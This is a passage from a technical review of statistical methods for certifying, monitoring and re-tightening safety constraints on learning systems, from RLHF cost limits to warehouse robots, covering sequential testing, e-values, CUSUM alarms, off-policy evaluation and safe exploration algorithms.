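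A second experiment used a larger model, 72,000 training samples and 4,000 samples for the safety test. It compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method with the same kind of cost limit but no margin or final test. Both produced safe models at limits of 0, −4 and −7. Only HC-RLHF did at −9 and −12, though each limit had only one run. The extra caution evidently did not make the model less useful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's answers for helpfulness in 55 per cent of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 30 per cent. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29 per cent.

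The certificate bounds the average cost, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on how often the model does harm. If 5 per cent of a model's answers were harmful and scored +10, and the rest scored −5, the average would be −4.25, so the model could pass at a limit of −4. To bound the violation rate, the developer would have to count the harmful answers and use the Clopper–Pearson bound.

### When the assumptions fail

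All of these certificates assume independent episodes. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies learned policies with the Clopper–Pearson bound, meets this assumption by drawing a new starting state and new disturbances for every episode. This is easy in a simulator but hard in a warehouse. Suppose the floor is wet on one day in 30, and the robot collides in 60 per cent of episodes on wet days and never on dry ones. Its true collision rate is 0.02, twice the tolerance.

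If each of the 299 test episodes took place on a different, randomly chosen day, the robot would have a 0.2 per cent chance of passing. The chance would be 97 per cent if they all took place on the same day, and about 71 per cent if they were spread evenly over ten days. The number of days matters far more here than the number of episodes.

A hidden common cause can also undermine calculations about tasks with several stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task, where each success counts as a violation. Suppose an agent has a 0.01 probability of succeeding at each of two stages. If its attempts are independent, it completes both stages with probability 0.0001, given one attempt at each. If a single hidden factor decides whether all its attempts in a run succeed, that probability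 is 0.01, a hundred times higher. Tests of each stage separately would look the same in both cases.

Test conditions must also resemble the conditions of use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that fails all ten trials at each of four stages of a task. If every failure in use sends the agent back to the start, these results certify that its chance of completing the task is at most 1 per cent over as many as 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results certify that limit for only 10 attempts. Both calculations assume that success is no more likely in use than in the test, which they call the transport assumption. The test results cannot show whether this is true.

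If 5 per cent of the warehouse robot's trips go through the narrow aisle, 299 clean episodes include only about 15 there. Those 15 show only that the collision rate in the aisle is below about 18 per cent, which is too weak a bound if more trips later go that way. More generally, if the distribution of episodes shifts by at most ε (in total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event), the violation rate can rise by at most ε. A shift of 0.01 could therefore double a tolerated rate of 0.01. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (2026) adds that if a developer estimates the size of the shift from data, part of the allowed error probability must be set aside for that estimate being wrong.

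A detector that misses violations weakens the certificate, and a developer who knows what fraction it misses can calculate by how much. If the person with the stop button notices only half of the violations, a policy with a violation rate of 0.02 appears to have a rate of 0.01. The 299 clean episodes then certify only a rate below 0.02, and the developer needs 598 to certify 0.01. If the detector misses one kind of violation entirely, such as light contact that injures someone's ankle, no number of episodes will reveal it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long. HC-RLHF's detector is its learned cost model, so its certificate is only as reliable as that model's estimates of harm.

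The policy has to stay fixed during the test and afterwards. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) shows how the mathematics depends on this. The policy is fixed before anyone draws the test episodes, so the results are independent samples of one unchanging quantity. If training changes the policy after the test, the certificate does not cover the new version.

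Even tiny updates can matter. If an update changes the robot's choice of action with a probability of 0.0001 at each step, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, about 9.5 per cent of episodes will contain at least one changed choice. In the worst case, all of these episodes end in collisions, and the collision rate rises from 0.01 to about 0.105. Most updates don't have this effect, but the certificate can't rule it out. The developer can run a frozen copy of the certified policy at the higher speed and continue training a second copy elsewhere, but the second copy will need its own test.

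### A guarantee that holds only on average

Some methods give a weaker guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) guarantees only that the expected loss is at most a chosen α. It starts with a policy known to be safe and a new, optimized policy whose safety is unknown. The new policy may make any action at most β times as likely as the safe policy would, so a larger β means a looser constraint. The method chooses β by reweighting the safe policy's records to estimate the risk at each value, so the new policy can be used without a trial period.

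This expectation averages over both the data the developer happened to collect and future episodes. With α = 0.01, the guarantee would still hold if 99 out of 100 warehouses got a robot that never collided and the other got one that collided in every episode. A high-probability certificate limits how many warehouses get a robot above the tolerance, but does not by itself limit how far above the tolerance those robots are.

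An average guarantee can be converted into a high-probability one. If the expected violation rate is at most α, Markov's inequality gives

Pr(violation rate > p0) ≤ α/p0

To get an error probability of 0.05 at p0 = 0.01, the developer would need α = 0.0005, a limit 20 times stricter than the tolerance.

An average guarantee requires far fewer episodes in the clean-record test. Suppose a robot that fails the test stays at the lower speed and so causes no collisions at the higher one. A policy with collision rate p contributes p·(1 − p)^n expected collisions per episode at the higher speed, which is never more than about 1/(e·(n + 1)). To keep this expected number below 0.01, the developer needs 37 clean episodes instead of 299. But a policy with a collision rate of 0.03 would pass the shorter test 32 per cent of the time. An insurer covering hundreds of warehouses might accept that, since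 the average determines its total bill. People who work alongside one particular robot have more reason to ask for 299 clean episodes.

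## Repeated testing while the learner keeps changing

A robot that fails the 299-episode test usually goes back to training and tries again, and every attempt gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. These chances add up quickly. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.03 passes the earlier 100-episode check 19 per cent of the time. If the robot takes that check ten times, with new episodes each time and no improvement in between, the chance that it passes at least once is

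1 − (1 − 0.1946)^10 ≈ 0.885

A certificate has the same problem to a lesser degree. A policy exactly at the tolerance has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test at δ = 0.05, but up to a 40 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten.

Statisticians call this the problem of optional stopping, because the tester can stop as soon as the result is favourable. It arises in clinical trials when researchers look at the results before the trial ends. Successive looks share much of their data, so the error grows more slowly than with fresh tests. Course notes from the University of Washington (2023) put the false-positive rate of a 5 per cent test at 14.2 per cent after five equally spaced looks and 19.3 per cent after ten. With fresh data for each test, the rates would be 22.6 and 40.1 per cent. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis*, which credits the calculation to Armitage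 and colleagues in 1969, gives 53 per cent for 1,000 looks. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is eventually certain.

### Splitting the error probability

The simplest correction divides δ by the number of looks. The chance that at least one of several tests goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, so ten tests at 0.005 have a combined error of at most 0.05. Each test then needs

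n ≥ ln(10/0.05) / ln(1/0.99) ≈ 527.2

or 528 clean episodes instead of 299. A hundred looks would raise the figure only to 757, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of looks. This is the Bonferroni correction, and *CORE-RL* uses it to divide a 10 per cent error among the different conditions in which it tests a policy.

Equal shares require the developer to know the number of tests in advance. Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, avoid this by giving later tests smaller shares. Their test number r receives

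δ / (κ·(r + 1)·ln²(r + 1)), with κ ≈ 2.11

and these shares never add up to more than δ, however many tests follow. At δ = 0.05, the first test gets about 0.025 and the tenth about 0.0004. The warehouse robot would need about 370 clean episodes to pass on its first attempt and about 785 on its tenth.

A developer who tests in simulation may prefer to run every update on the same stored scenarios, but this risks tuning later updates to those scenarios. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) limits the risk by telling the developer only whether each update passed. The developer's next update can still depend on the earlier results, so ten rounds of testing could involve any of 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 different updates. Dividing δ by 1,023 covers all of them. Each update then needs a clean record on the same 988 scenarios, whereas ten separate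 tests would need 5,280 fresh episodes in total.

Feng and colleagues consider this correction too cautious because most updates are improvements and are very similar to one another. They reduce the caution by passing an approved update's share of the allowed error on to later tests. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024), in *CSPI-MT*, also make use of similarity. They test several candidate policies on one data set, with bounds that account for the correlation between the candidates' results.

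### Boundaries for planned looks

Equal splitting also overcorrects when each look adds to the same pool of data. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that ten looks, each at a significance level of 1.07 per cent, keep the overall error at 5 per cent. Equal splitting would set each level at 0.5 per cent.

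In a group sequential design, researchers fix the maximum number of looks and compare a statistic z with a boundary at each one. z is the distance between the result and "no effect" in standard errors. A single 5 per cent test uses a boundary of 1.96. For five looks, *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives a constant boundary of 2.41 for Pocock's method and a falling boundary of 2.04·√(5/k) at look k for O'Brien and Fleming's. The next table shows the corresponding significance levels from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*.

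| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early, but its final test is much stricter than an ordinary one. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary makes it almost impossible to stop very early and leaves the final test nearly unchanged. DeMets and Lan justify early caution by noting that the first patients in a trial are not always representative of later ones. A robot's first few days on a new floor may also be unrepresentative, so the O'Brien–Fleming boundary seems the better choice for loosening a constraint.

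### Calendar time and information time

Both boundaries assume a fixed number of looks, with equal amounts of new data between them. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, broke this assumption. Its monitoring board had scheduled seven meetings by date, and the number of deaths between meetings varied. At the sixth meeting, z was 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23, and the trial stopped almost a year early. Critics later asked what the boundary would have been if the board had called an extra meeting.

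Lan and DeMets proposed the alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the total error a trial may have used by any point. The function depends on the information fraction t, which runs from 0 to 1. *Group sequential procedures* (Lan and DeMets, 1989) defines information time as the proportion of the maximum number of subjects or events already observed, and calendar time as the proportion of the trial's planned duration that has passed. In a trial that counts deaths, a month without a death uses up calendar time but adds no information.

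Two common spending functions imitate the older boundaries, with Φ as the cumulative normal distribution and z* as the boundary for a single test:

O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 − 2Φ(z*/√t)

Pocock type: α·ln(1 + (e − 1)·t)

A simpler choice is to release the error in proportion to t, which Penn State's *Alpha Spending Function approach* describes as a compromise between the two. Suppose the warehouse developer plans up to 1,500 test episodes, looks at the results after every 500, and releases δ = 0.05 this way. At each look, the developer allows the largest total number of collisions that keeps the cumulative chance of a wrong pass within the amount released so far.

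| Episodes so far | Error released | Collisions allowed | Chance that a policy at the tolerance has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0167 | 0 | 0.0066 |
| 1,000 | 0.0333 | 4 | 0.0324 |
| 1,500 | 0.0500 | 7 | 0.0399 |

A single test of 1,500 episodes would have allowed 8 collisions, so the two extra looks lower the final limit by one. But they give a policy with a true collision rate of 0.001 a 61 per cent chance of finishing after 500 episodes and a more than 99 per cent chance of finishing by 1,000. If the developer had applied an ordinary 5 per cent test at all three looks, the overall error would have been 7.6 per cent. An early pass also makes the policy look better than it is. A robot that passes at the first look has a measured collision rate of zero, and according to Penn State's course page, such estimates are more biased the earlier a trial stops.

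Now suppose the developer scheduled the three looks at monthly intervals, but repairs kept the robot off the floor. It completed 150 episodes in the first month, too few to pass even without a collision, and had reached 550 by the end of the second, with one collision. A policy whose collision rate is exactly at the tolerance would have one or no collisions in 550 episodes with probability 0.026. The robot therefore passes if the error is released by calendar time, since two-thirds of the schedule has elapsed and 0.033 is available. It does not pass if the error is released by information time, because it has completed only 37 per cent of the planned episodes and just 0.018 is available.

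The developer can use either calendar time or information time and keep the total error within 0.05, as long as the choice is made in advance. With calendar time, the date determines how much error the developer may risk, but the robot still has to pass a test before its speed cap rises. A fixed schedule raises the cap on the date alone. Information time is closer to a schedule based on evidence, because a month in the repair shop doesn't bring the robot closer to the higher speed.

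Information time is a fraction of a planned total. If a trial must end on a set date, nobody knows in advance how many events it will record. *Implementation of Group Sequential Logrank Tests in a Maximum Duration Trial* estimates the fraction from the total time patients have spent in the trial. A warehouse developer with a fixed test period would have to make a similar guess from the expected number of episodes.

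### Looking after every episode

A confidence sequence removes the need to plan the looks. The ordinary upper bound U is reliable at one number of episodes, chosen in advance. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) defines a confidence sequence by a stronger requirement, which for an upper bound on the violation rate p becomes

Pr(p ≤ U_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

The developer can check U_n after every episode and raise the speed cap the first time it falls to p0.

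E-values provide one way to construct such a test. An e-value is a non-negative number that measures evidence against a hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Take the hypothesis that the robot's risk is at least p0. The evidence E starts at 1, and each episode multiplies it by

1 + λ(p0 − Z)

where Z is 1 after a collision and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1/(1 − p0), before the episode. If the robot's risk is at least p0, this factor averages at most 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that E ever reaches 1/δ to at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the robot passes when E reaches 20.

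In an example from Trakas and colleagues, the tolerance is 0.1 and λ is 0.5, so each clean step multiplies the evidence by 1.05 and each bad step multiplies it by 0.55. The evidence passes 20 after 62 clean steps in a row. For the warehouse tolerance of 0.01, the largest permitted λ makes each clean episode multiply the evidence by 1/0.99. The robot then passes after 299 clean episodes, the same number as in the ordinary test, but a single collision permanently reduces the evidence to zero. With λ = 0.8, a clean episode multiplies the evidence by 1.008 and a collision multiplies it by 0.208, so the robot can recover from a collision with about 197 more clean episodes.

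The next table compares this e-value test at λ = 0.8 with ordinary tests at the same δ. Only the ordinary tests require the developer to choose a row before starting.

| Collisions | Episodes needed, ordinary test | Episodes needed, e-value test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 376 |
| 1 | 473 | 575 |
| 3 | 773 | 971 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 1,367 |
| 10 | 1,693 | 2,357 |

Being able to check the evidence at any time requires 22 to 39 per cent more episodes here. Trakas and colleagues reduce the dependence on λ by running several values in parallel and averaging the evidence.

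The wait depends much more on how safe the policy is. With the best λ for each case, a policy with a true rate of 0.001 needs about 445 episodes on average, one at 0.005 about 1,940, one at 0.008 about 13,800 and one at 0.009 about 57,000. Halving the gap between the true rate and the tolerance, from 0.002 to 0.001, roughly quadruples the wait. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) proves that for any sequential test, the number of observations needed grows at least in proportion to ln(1/δ) divided by the square of this gap. Making the policy safer therefore shortens the wait more than improving the test does.

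Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) argue in *Confidence Horizons* that confidence sequences are wider partly because they remain valid for an unlimited number of observations, a guarantee that nobody needs. Their own intervals are narrower because they are valid only between a first look and a chosen last one. Two versions are continuous forms of the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming boundaries. However, the method relies on a large-sample approximation and on the measured standard deviation, which is zero when no collisions have been recorded. It therefore suits graded costs better than rare collisions.

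### Every update makes a new policy

Everything so far assumes that the robot's policy stays the same while evidence accumulates. Suppose the robot completes 250 clean episodes with a true risk of 0.001, and then an update raises the risk to 0.03. If the developer counts the old episodes towards the required 299, the new policy has about a 22 per cent chance of completing the remaining 49 cleanly. If the new policy had to complete all 299, its chance would be about one in 9,000.

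The e-value test remains valid when the policy changes, but a pass then shows only that the risk was below the tolerance at some point during the test. This is because a pass rejects the hypothesis that the risk was at or above the tolerance throughout. Trakas and colleagues illustrate this with simulated stock prices, where the hypothesis concerns the chance of a large daily loss. One limit passed on day 725, when its risk was acceptable, but the risk later rose above the tolerance again.

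A developer can keep a frozen, certified copy in use while testing later versions from scratch, but testing every version is rarely practical. In a run of 976 updates, like those of SafeExplorer, each version would need 983 clean episodes to keep the overall error at 0.05, or about 960,000 episodes in total. The guarantee in *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025) weakens for the same reason as updates accumulate. Successive policies all meet q constraints through H updates with probability at least 1 − 2qHδ, so longer runs need a smaller δ and more data per update.

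The alternative is to assume a limit on how fast the risk can rise. A developer could certify the robot at 0.005 instead of 0.01, which takes 598 clean episodes, and treat the difference as a buffer. If no update can raise the risk by more than 0.0001, the certificate lasts for 50 updates. This bound is hard to justify from the size of the updates alone, because in an episode of 1,000 steps, the probability that an update changes the robot's choice would have to be at most about one in ten million per step.

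Trakas and colleagues use such a buffer for a simulated robot in a maze. The robot keeps a safety margin to allow for errors in its model and may shrink it as evidence accumulates. Their experiment changes the robot's surroundings and the disturbances it meets, rather than a policy in training, but the same reasoning applies to training. They calculate how much the risk could have risen since each test and use a smaller margin only while the buffer covers that rise. In most of their settings, new tests start every 50 steps, and the robot returns to its full margin whenever no certificate is still good enough.

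The benefit depended on how precisely they could bound the change. In one setting, with a crude bound, the average margin was 97 per cent of the full one, and the robot took 54.4 seconds to finish, no faster than with the full margin throughout. A sharper bound, based on the shapes of nearby obstacles, cut the average margin to 52 per cent and the time to 51.3 seconds. The risk stayed within its limit in all 200 runs with either bound. Two other methods, which aim only for an acceptable long-run average, went over the limit at some point in as many as 99.5 and 65.5 per cent of runs. (The limit was a loose one: a 30 per cent chance at each step of breaking a condition stricter than avoiding a collision.)

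Khosravi and Huo study models that keep updating while they are tested. Their example is a hospital's language model that retrains every week on local data, under a contract that lets at most 5 per cent of its released answers fail an automatic check. Their method tests several confidence thresholds at once and releases an answer only if its confidence clears a certified threshold. The model may change between answers but not while producing one. At set intervals, the method discards its certificates and starts new tests with a smaller share of δ. Over 10,300 rounds with models that kept training, it was the only one of ten methods that kept failures within its bound and still released answers in every trial. The bound allows the failure rate to exceed 5 per cent by an amount that shrinks as more answers are released, and it assumes limited change within each interval.

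Some running guarantees concern performance rather than safety. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes certificates that an algorithm recalculates in every episode to bound how far its current policy's return falls short of the best possible return.

Risk can also build up when a developer compares each update only with the one before. Suppose the rule accepts any version whose risk is at most 0.002 higher than its predecessor's. Five updates could then raise the robot's risk from 0.005 to 0.015 without breaking the rule. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it with diagnostic software. Each new version lost a little on one measure of accuracy and gained less on the other. Both measures consistently declined under a rule that compared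 each version with the last approved one. Rules that compared each version with every approved one, and also budgeted the total error, kept the decline under control.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that even those rules control error only when the data come from a distribution that does not change over the whole period. A fixed tolerance such as p0 keeps the standard from slipping, but the developer still has to notice if the warehouse changes.

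### Tightening the constraint again

Once the robot is allowed the higher speed, the developer needs to notice if it becomes dangerous. A common tool for this is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which comes from quality control in factories. It keeps a running score that rises with each bad result, falls with each good one and never drops below zero. It raises an alarm when the score passes a limit.

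The sizes of the steps come from comparing an acceptable rate with a bad one, say 0.005 and 0.05. A collision is ten times as likely at the bad rate, whereas a clean episode is only slightly less likely. On a logarithmic scale, one collision outweighs about 50 clean episodes:

ln(0.05/0.005) / ln(0.995/0.95) ≈ 50

So each collision adds 50 points and each clean episode removes 1. With a limit of 50 points, the alarm sounds when a second collision occurs within 50 episodes of the first. A limit of 100 requires a denser cluster of collisions. The next table gives the average number of episodes before an alarm, starting from a score of zero.

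| True violation rate | Limit of 50 | Limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1,102 | 7,778 |
| 0.01 | 353 | 1,281 |
| 0.02 | 129 | 284 |
| 0.05 | 42 | 67 |

The stricter limit catches a robot at the bad rate after about two collisions instead of three. It also gives a false alarm roughly every 1,100 episodes for a robot with half the tolerated risk. If that robot then had to pass the earlier 1,693-episode test to get its speed back, it would spend more time testing than working. The higher limit makes the time between its false alarms about seven times as long, but allows one or two extra collisions when something has gone wrong. Both limits are slow to detect a small rise in risk. At a rate of 0.02, twice the tolerance, the robot averages between two and six collisions before the alarm.

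The developer should demand strong evidence of safety before raising the speed cap but lower it on a suspicion of danger, because a mistaken loosening exposes people to a dangerous robot, while a mistaken tightening only slows a safe one for a while. If lowering the cap also required 95 per cent confidence that the risk exceeded 0.01, a robot with a doubtful record would keep the higher speed while the evidence came in. Regulators make a similar distinction when they suspend an automated vehicle's permit before an investigation is complete.

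Clinical trials set unequal boundaries for the same reason. The protocol of a trial of chloroquine and other drugs, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety*, sets the boundaries at the first look at 2.37 for harm and 4.33 for benefit. Results for a drug with no effect would cross the harm boundary by chance about a thousand times as often as the benefit boundary. At the third look, both boundaries are 2.36. DeMets and Lan describe a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats that stopped because of unexpected harm when less than 10 per cent of its expected events had been recorded.

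Human judgement can also safely depart from the testing rule, but only on the side of caution. DeMets and Lan note that a monitoring committee may let a trial continue after it crosses the boundary for benefit, which lowers the chance of a false positive. A warehouse manager can likewise refuse to raise the speed cap after a pass without weakening the certificate, but raising it before a pass would remove the guarantee.

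After an alarm, the robot must pass a new test to regain the higher speed, and the error allowed for that test must come out of the same total. If the developer instead allowed a 5 per cent error for each new test, a robot whose risk stayed at the tolerance could go back and forth between the two speeds. By the fourteenth test, the chance of at least one mistaken pass could be more than half.

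## Evidence gathered under a constraint and the risk beyond it

Every certificate so far has required the robot to drive at the higher speed before anyone knew whether that was safe. The developer would prefer to use the thousands of episodes already collected at the lower speed, but these include no fast driving, so they provide very little evidence about what the robot would do under a higher cap. Any constraint creates the same gap, because data collected at a strict level leave out the states and actions that a looser level allows.

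### When there is nothing to reweight

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how one policy would perform from records of another. The usual tool is importance weighting, which Thomas and colleagues used to test policies without running them. Suppose that in situation x an old policy takes action a with probability π_b(a|x), and a new policy takes it with probability π_e(a|x). If c is the resulting harm, then

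average harm under π_e = average, over the old records, of c·π_e(a|x)/π_b(a|x)

A shield that always blocks an action sets π_b to zero, so the records contain no examples of it to reweight.

The resulting error is easy to miss. Suppose the warehouse robot picks one speed per episode. Under the old cap, it always drove at 1 metre a second and collided in 0.2 per cent of episodes. The new policy would drive at 2 metres a second in 40 per cent of episodes and collide in 5 per cent of those. If the slower episodes kept their old collision rate, the overall rate would be 2.12 per cent. The weighted estimate is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 per cent, because the old data contain no fast episodes. For the same reason, no infinite weight appears in the calculation, and the only sign of the error is that the weights average 0.6 instead of 1.

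Longer episodes widen the gap. If the new policy exceeds the old cap on one step in 1,000, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the new policy does something the old policy never did in about 63 per cent of episodes.

In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023) split the average into a part that the records cover, which they estimate by weighting, and a part that the records don't cover, for which they calculate a range. If the developer knows only that harm lies between 0 and 1, the fast episodes could add anything from 0 to 0.4, so the robot's collision rate is between 0.0012 and 0.4012. The upper end of the range would meet the tolerance of 0.01 only if the policy drove fast in less than about 0.8 per cent of episodes.

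A narrower range requires an assumption about how the unseen cases resemble the seen ones. Khan and colleagues assume smoothness, meaning that the average outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two situations. They suggest trying several values of L to see how much the conclusion depends on it. They also show that unobserved situations don't help to bound one another. Extrapolating from 1 metre a second to 1.5 and then to 2 therefore gives no tighter bound than extrapolating straight to 2, unless the developer collects data at 1.5.

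*DOLCE* (2025) describes another option, which is to evaluate a different policy, one that stays within what the records cover.

### Small steps and smoothness

Suppose the developer is willing to assume that the collision rate rises by at most L = 0.02 for each extra metre a second. If a test certifies a rate below U at the present cap, the developer can raise the cap by

(p0 − U)/L

and the rate will still be within p0. With U = 0.005, which takes 598 clean episodes, each step is 0.25 metres a second. The robot gets from 1 to 2 metres a second in four steps, with a test before each. A smaller U allows longer steps but needs longer tests. The total number of episodes is roughly proportional to 1/(U·(p0 − U)), which is smallest when U is half the tolerance.

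Dividing δ = 0.05 among the four tests raises the requirement for each to 875 clean episodes, or 3,500 in all. A direct test at 2 metres a second needs only 299. The four tests take more episodes, but they limit the risk during testing because the robot runs only at speeds the previous test has covered.

All of this depends on L. If the robot's braking distance exceeds its sensor range at 1.8 metres a second, collisions could increase abruptly at that speed, and slower tests would not show this.

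SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, automates small steps of this kind. It needs a measurement that changes gradually, so a count of collisions would suit it badly. The warehouse developer could instead measure f(v), the smallest gap between the robot and any obstacle when the cap is v, and require it to stay above h = 0.1 metres. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ(v) and a standard deviation σ(v) for every setting, including untested ones. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, set out the algorithm, which starts from a few settings known to be safe and repeats four steps:

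1. Compute a lower limit, μ(v) − βσ(v), and an upper limit, μ(v) + βσ(v), for each setting.
2. Add a setting v′ to the safe set if, for some v already in the set, the lower limit at v minus L·|v − v′| is at least h.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might perform best and those that might enlarge the set.
4. Test whichever of these has the widest interval, and update the model.

If the lower limit on the gap is 0.5 metres at a speed of 1 metre a second, and the gap can shrink by at most 0.8 metres for each extra metre a second, the safe set extends to 1.5 metres a second. The robot can learn from a narrowing gap without hitting anything.

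With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting, provided that L is right and β is large enough for the intervals to hold everywhere and at all times. Calculating such a β requires a bound on how complicated f is (its norm in a certain space of functions), which developers rarely have. Every implementation Fiedler and colleagues knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as β = 2. They tried this value on 100 artificial functions with 10,000 data sets each, and on average the function left its interval somewhere in 27 per cent of the data sets. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, and 2,862 runs tested an unsafe setting.

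Their alternative, LoSBO, guarantees safety without the bound on complexity, but it still requires L. The developer can't safely estimate L by experiment, because the experiments would have to be safe too. SafeOpt also never removes a setting from the safe set, and *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) builds the same requirement into its version. A developer who uses SafeOpt therefore needs a separate alarm to signal when to tighten the constraint.

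*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) presents a method that expands a safe region of states while improving the policy. The paper states that such safe learning is impossible without further assumptions. It assumes that the system responds smoothly, that the model's confidence intervals are correct, and that the developer has a starting policy that is safe in some small region. Safety here means that the system returns to its target state. The method checks this with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that resembles energy. If the function falls at every step throughout a suitable region, the system stays in that region and settles at the target.

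The program finds the largest region in which the function falls even under the model's most pessimistic prediction. It then takes a measurement where the model is least certain, choosing only actions that keep the system inside the region. As more data come in, the intervals narrow and the region grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, the certified region always lies within the truly safe region.

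Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the certified region had grown, the policy performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. But they too set β = 2, which gives high confidence about each state separately but not about all of them together. Their method also checks a grid of states, which becomes impractically large for a robot with many joints.

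Later methods build in the smoothness assumption differently. One version of *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) drops L and relies on the Gaussian process's length scale, which sets how far the model generalizes from each measurement. A length scale that is too long would make untested states look safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enforces the constraints on many plausible models sampled from the Gaussian process. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the truth.

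### Staying close to a trusted policy

Conformal Policy Control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, avoids extrapolation by keeping a new policy close to a safe one. It gives each action a probability proportional to

min(π_new(a|x), β·π_safe(a|x))

and rescales the results to add up to 1. To choose β, it starts with a small value, which reproduces the safe policy, and tries larger ones in turn. Each reweighted estimate of the risk includes a penalty, as if the next episode were certain to cause the worst possible loss and had the largest weight that any episode could have. The search stops when the estimate exceeds α, and the method uses the last value that passed.

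The table applies this to a robot that chooses among three speeds. The last column gives the number of clean episodes needed from the safe policy before the check passes at α = 0.01. This number is about 99 times the largest weight.

| Policy | Slow | Medium | Fast | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 99 |
| Capped, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 330 |
| Capped, β = 5 or more | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0 | 707 |
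| New policy, uncapped | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | No number is enough |

Conformal Policy Control can make the robot choose the medium speed seven times as often without any trial runs. But no value of β gives the fast speed a probability above zero, because β times zero is zero. The method can therefore loosen a limit on how often the robot takes an action, but it can't allow an action that a shield has always blocked.

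The guarantee also has an allowance for instability:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·ε

B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures the relative change in the chosen β if one record were replaced. For the warehouse robot, with B = 1 and α = 0.01, an ε of 0.01 would nearly double the permitted risk. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but Prinster's group had to approximate them in their experiments.

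Failures in the experiments did little harm. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without Conformal Policy Control, more than 80 per cent of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. The method kept this rate under control, and limits above 0.6 led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. In another experiment, which selected training data for prediction models, the method held violations to a target of 0.2 while the models' errors fell. These limits are far looser than the warehouse tolerance.

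The warehouse developer could make the records cover the fast speed by letting the shield permit it in, say, 1 per cent of episodes. A policy that drives fast 30 per cent of the time would then have a largest weight of 30, and the check would need about 2,970 clean episodes, including about 30 fast ones. Reweighting makes good use of fast episodes but still requires running them, and a learner with a risk of 0.094 at the fast speed would have about three collisions in those 30.

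### Shields rebuilt from new data

The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues collects such data throughout training. Their program is given the possible transitions between states but not their probabilities. Every 1,000 episodes it re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield. In the standard setting, the shield allows an action if the agent can then keep the risk of a violation over the next 100 steps to 5 per cent or less. When no action qualifies, as often happens early in training, the shield allows actions whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest available.

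Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on 5 per cent of steps and pick any action at random, so that an over-cautious shield would not stop exploration. When they restricted these random choices to actions the shield permitted, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. The exploration that makes the shield less cautious happens without the shield's protection, so the developer has to be able to tolerate the consequences.

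A cautious shield doesn't always produce a safer policy. In a task that involved avoiding another aircraft, the agent found a mediocre route early and flew it often. Its estimates for that route became precise, while those for other routes stayed imprecise. The shield then kept the agent on the familiar route, even where a safer one may have existed.

The trade-off was clearest in a task where the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. The next table shows how the final policy changed with the number of steps the shield looked ahead, averaged over 100 runs. A longer lookahead includes more future risk, which makes the shield stricter.

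| Steps ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
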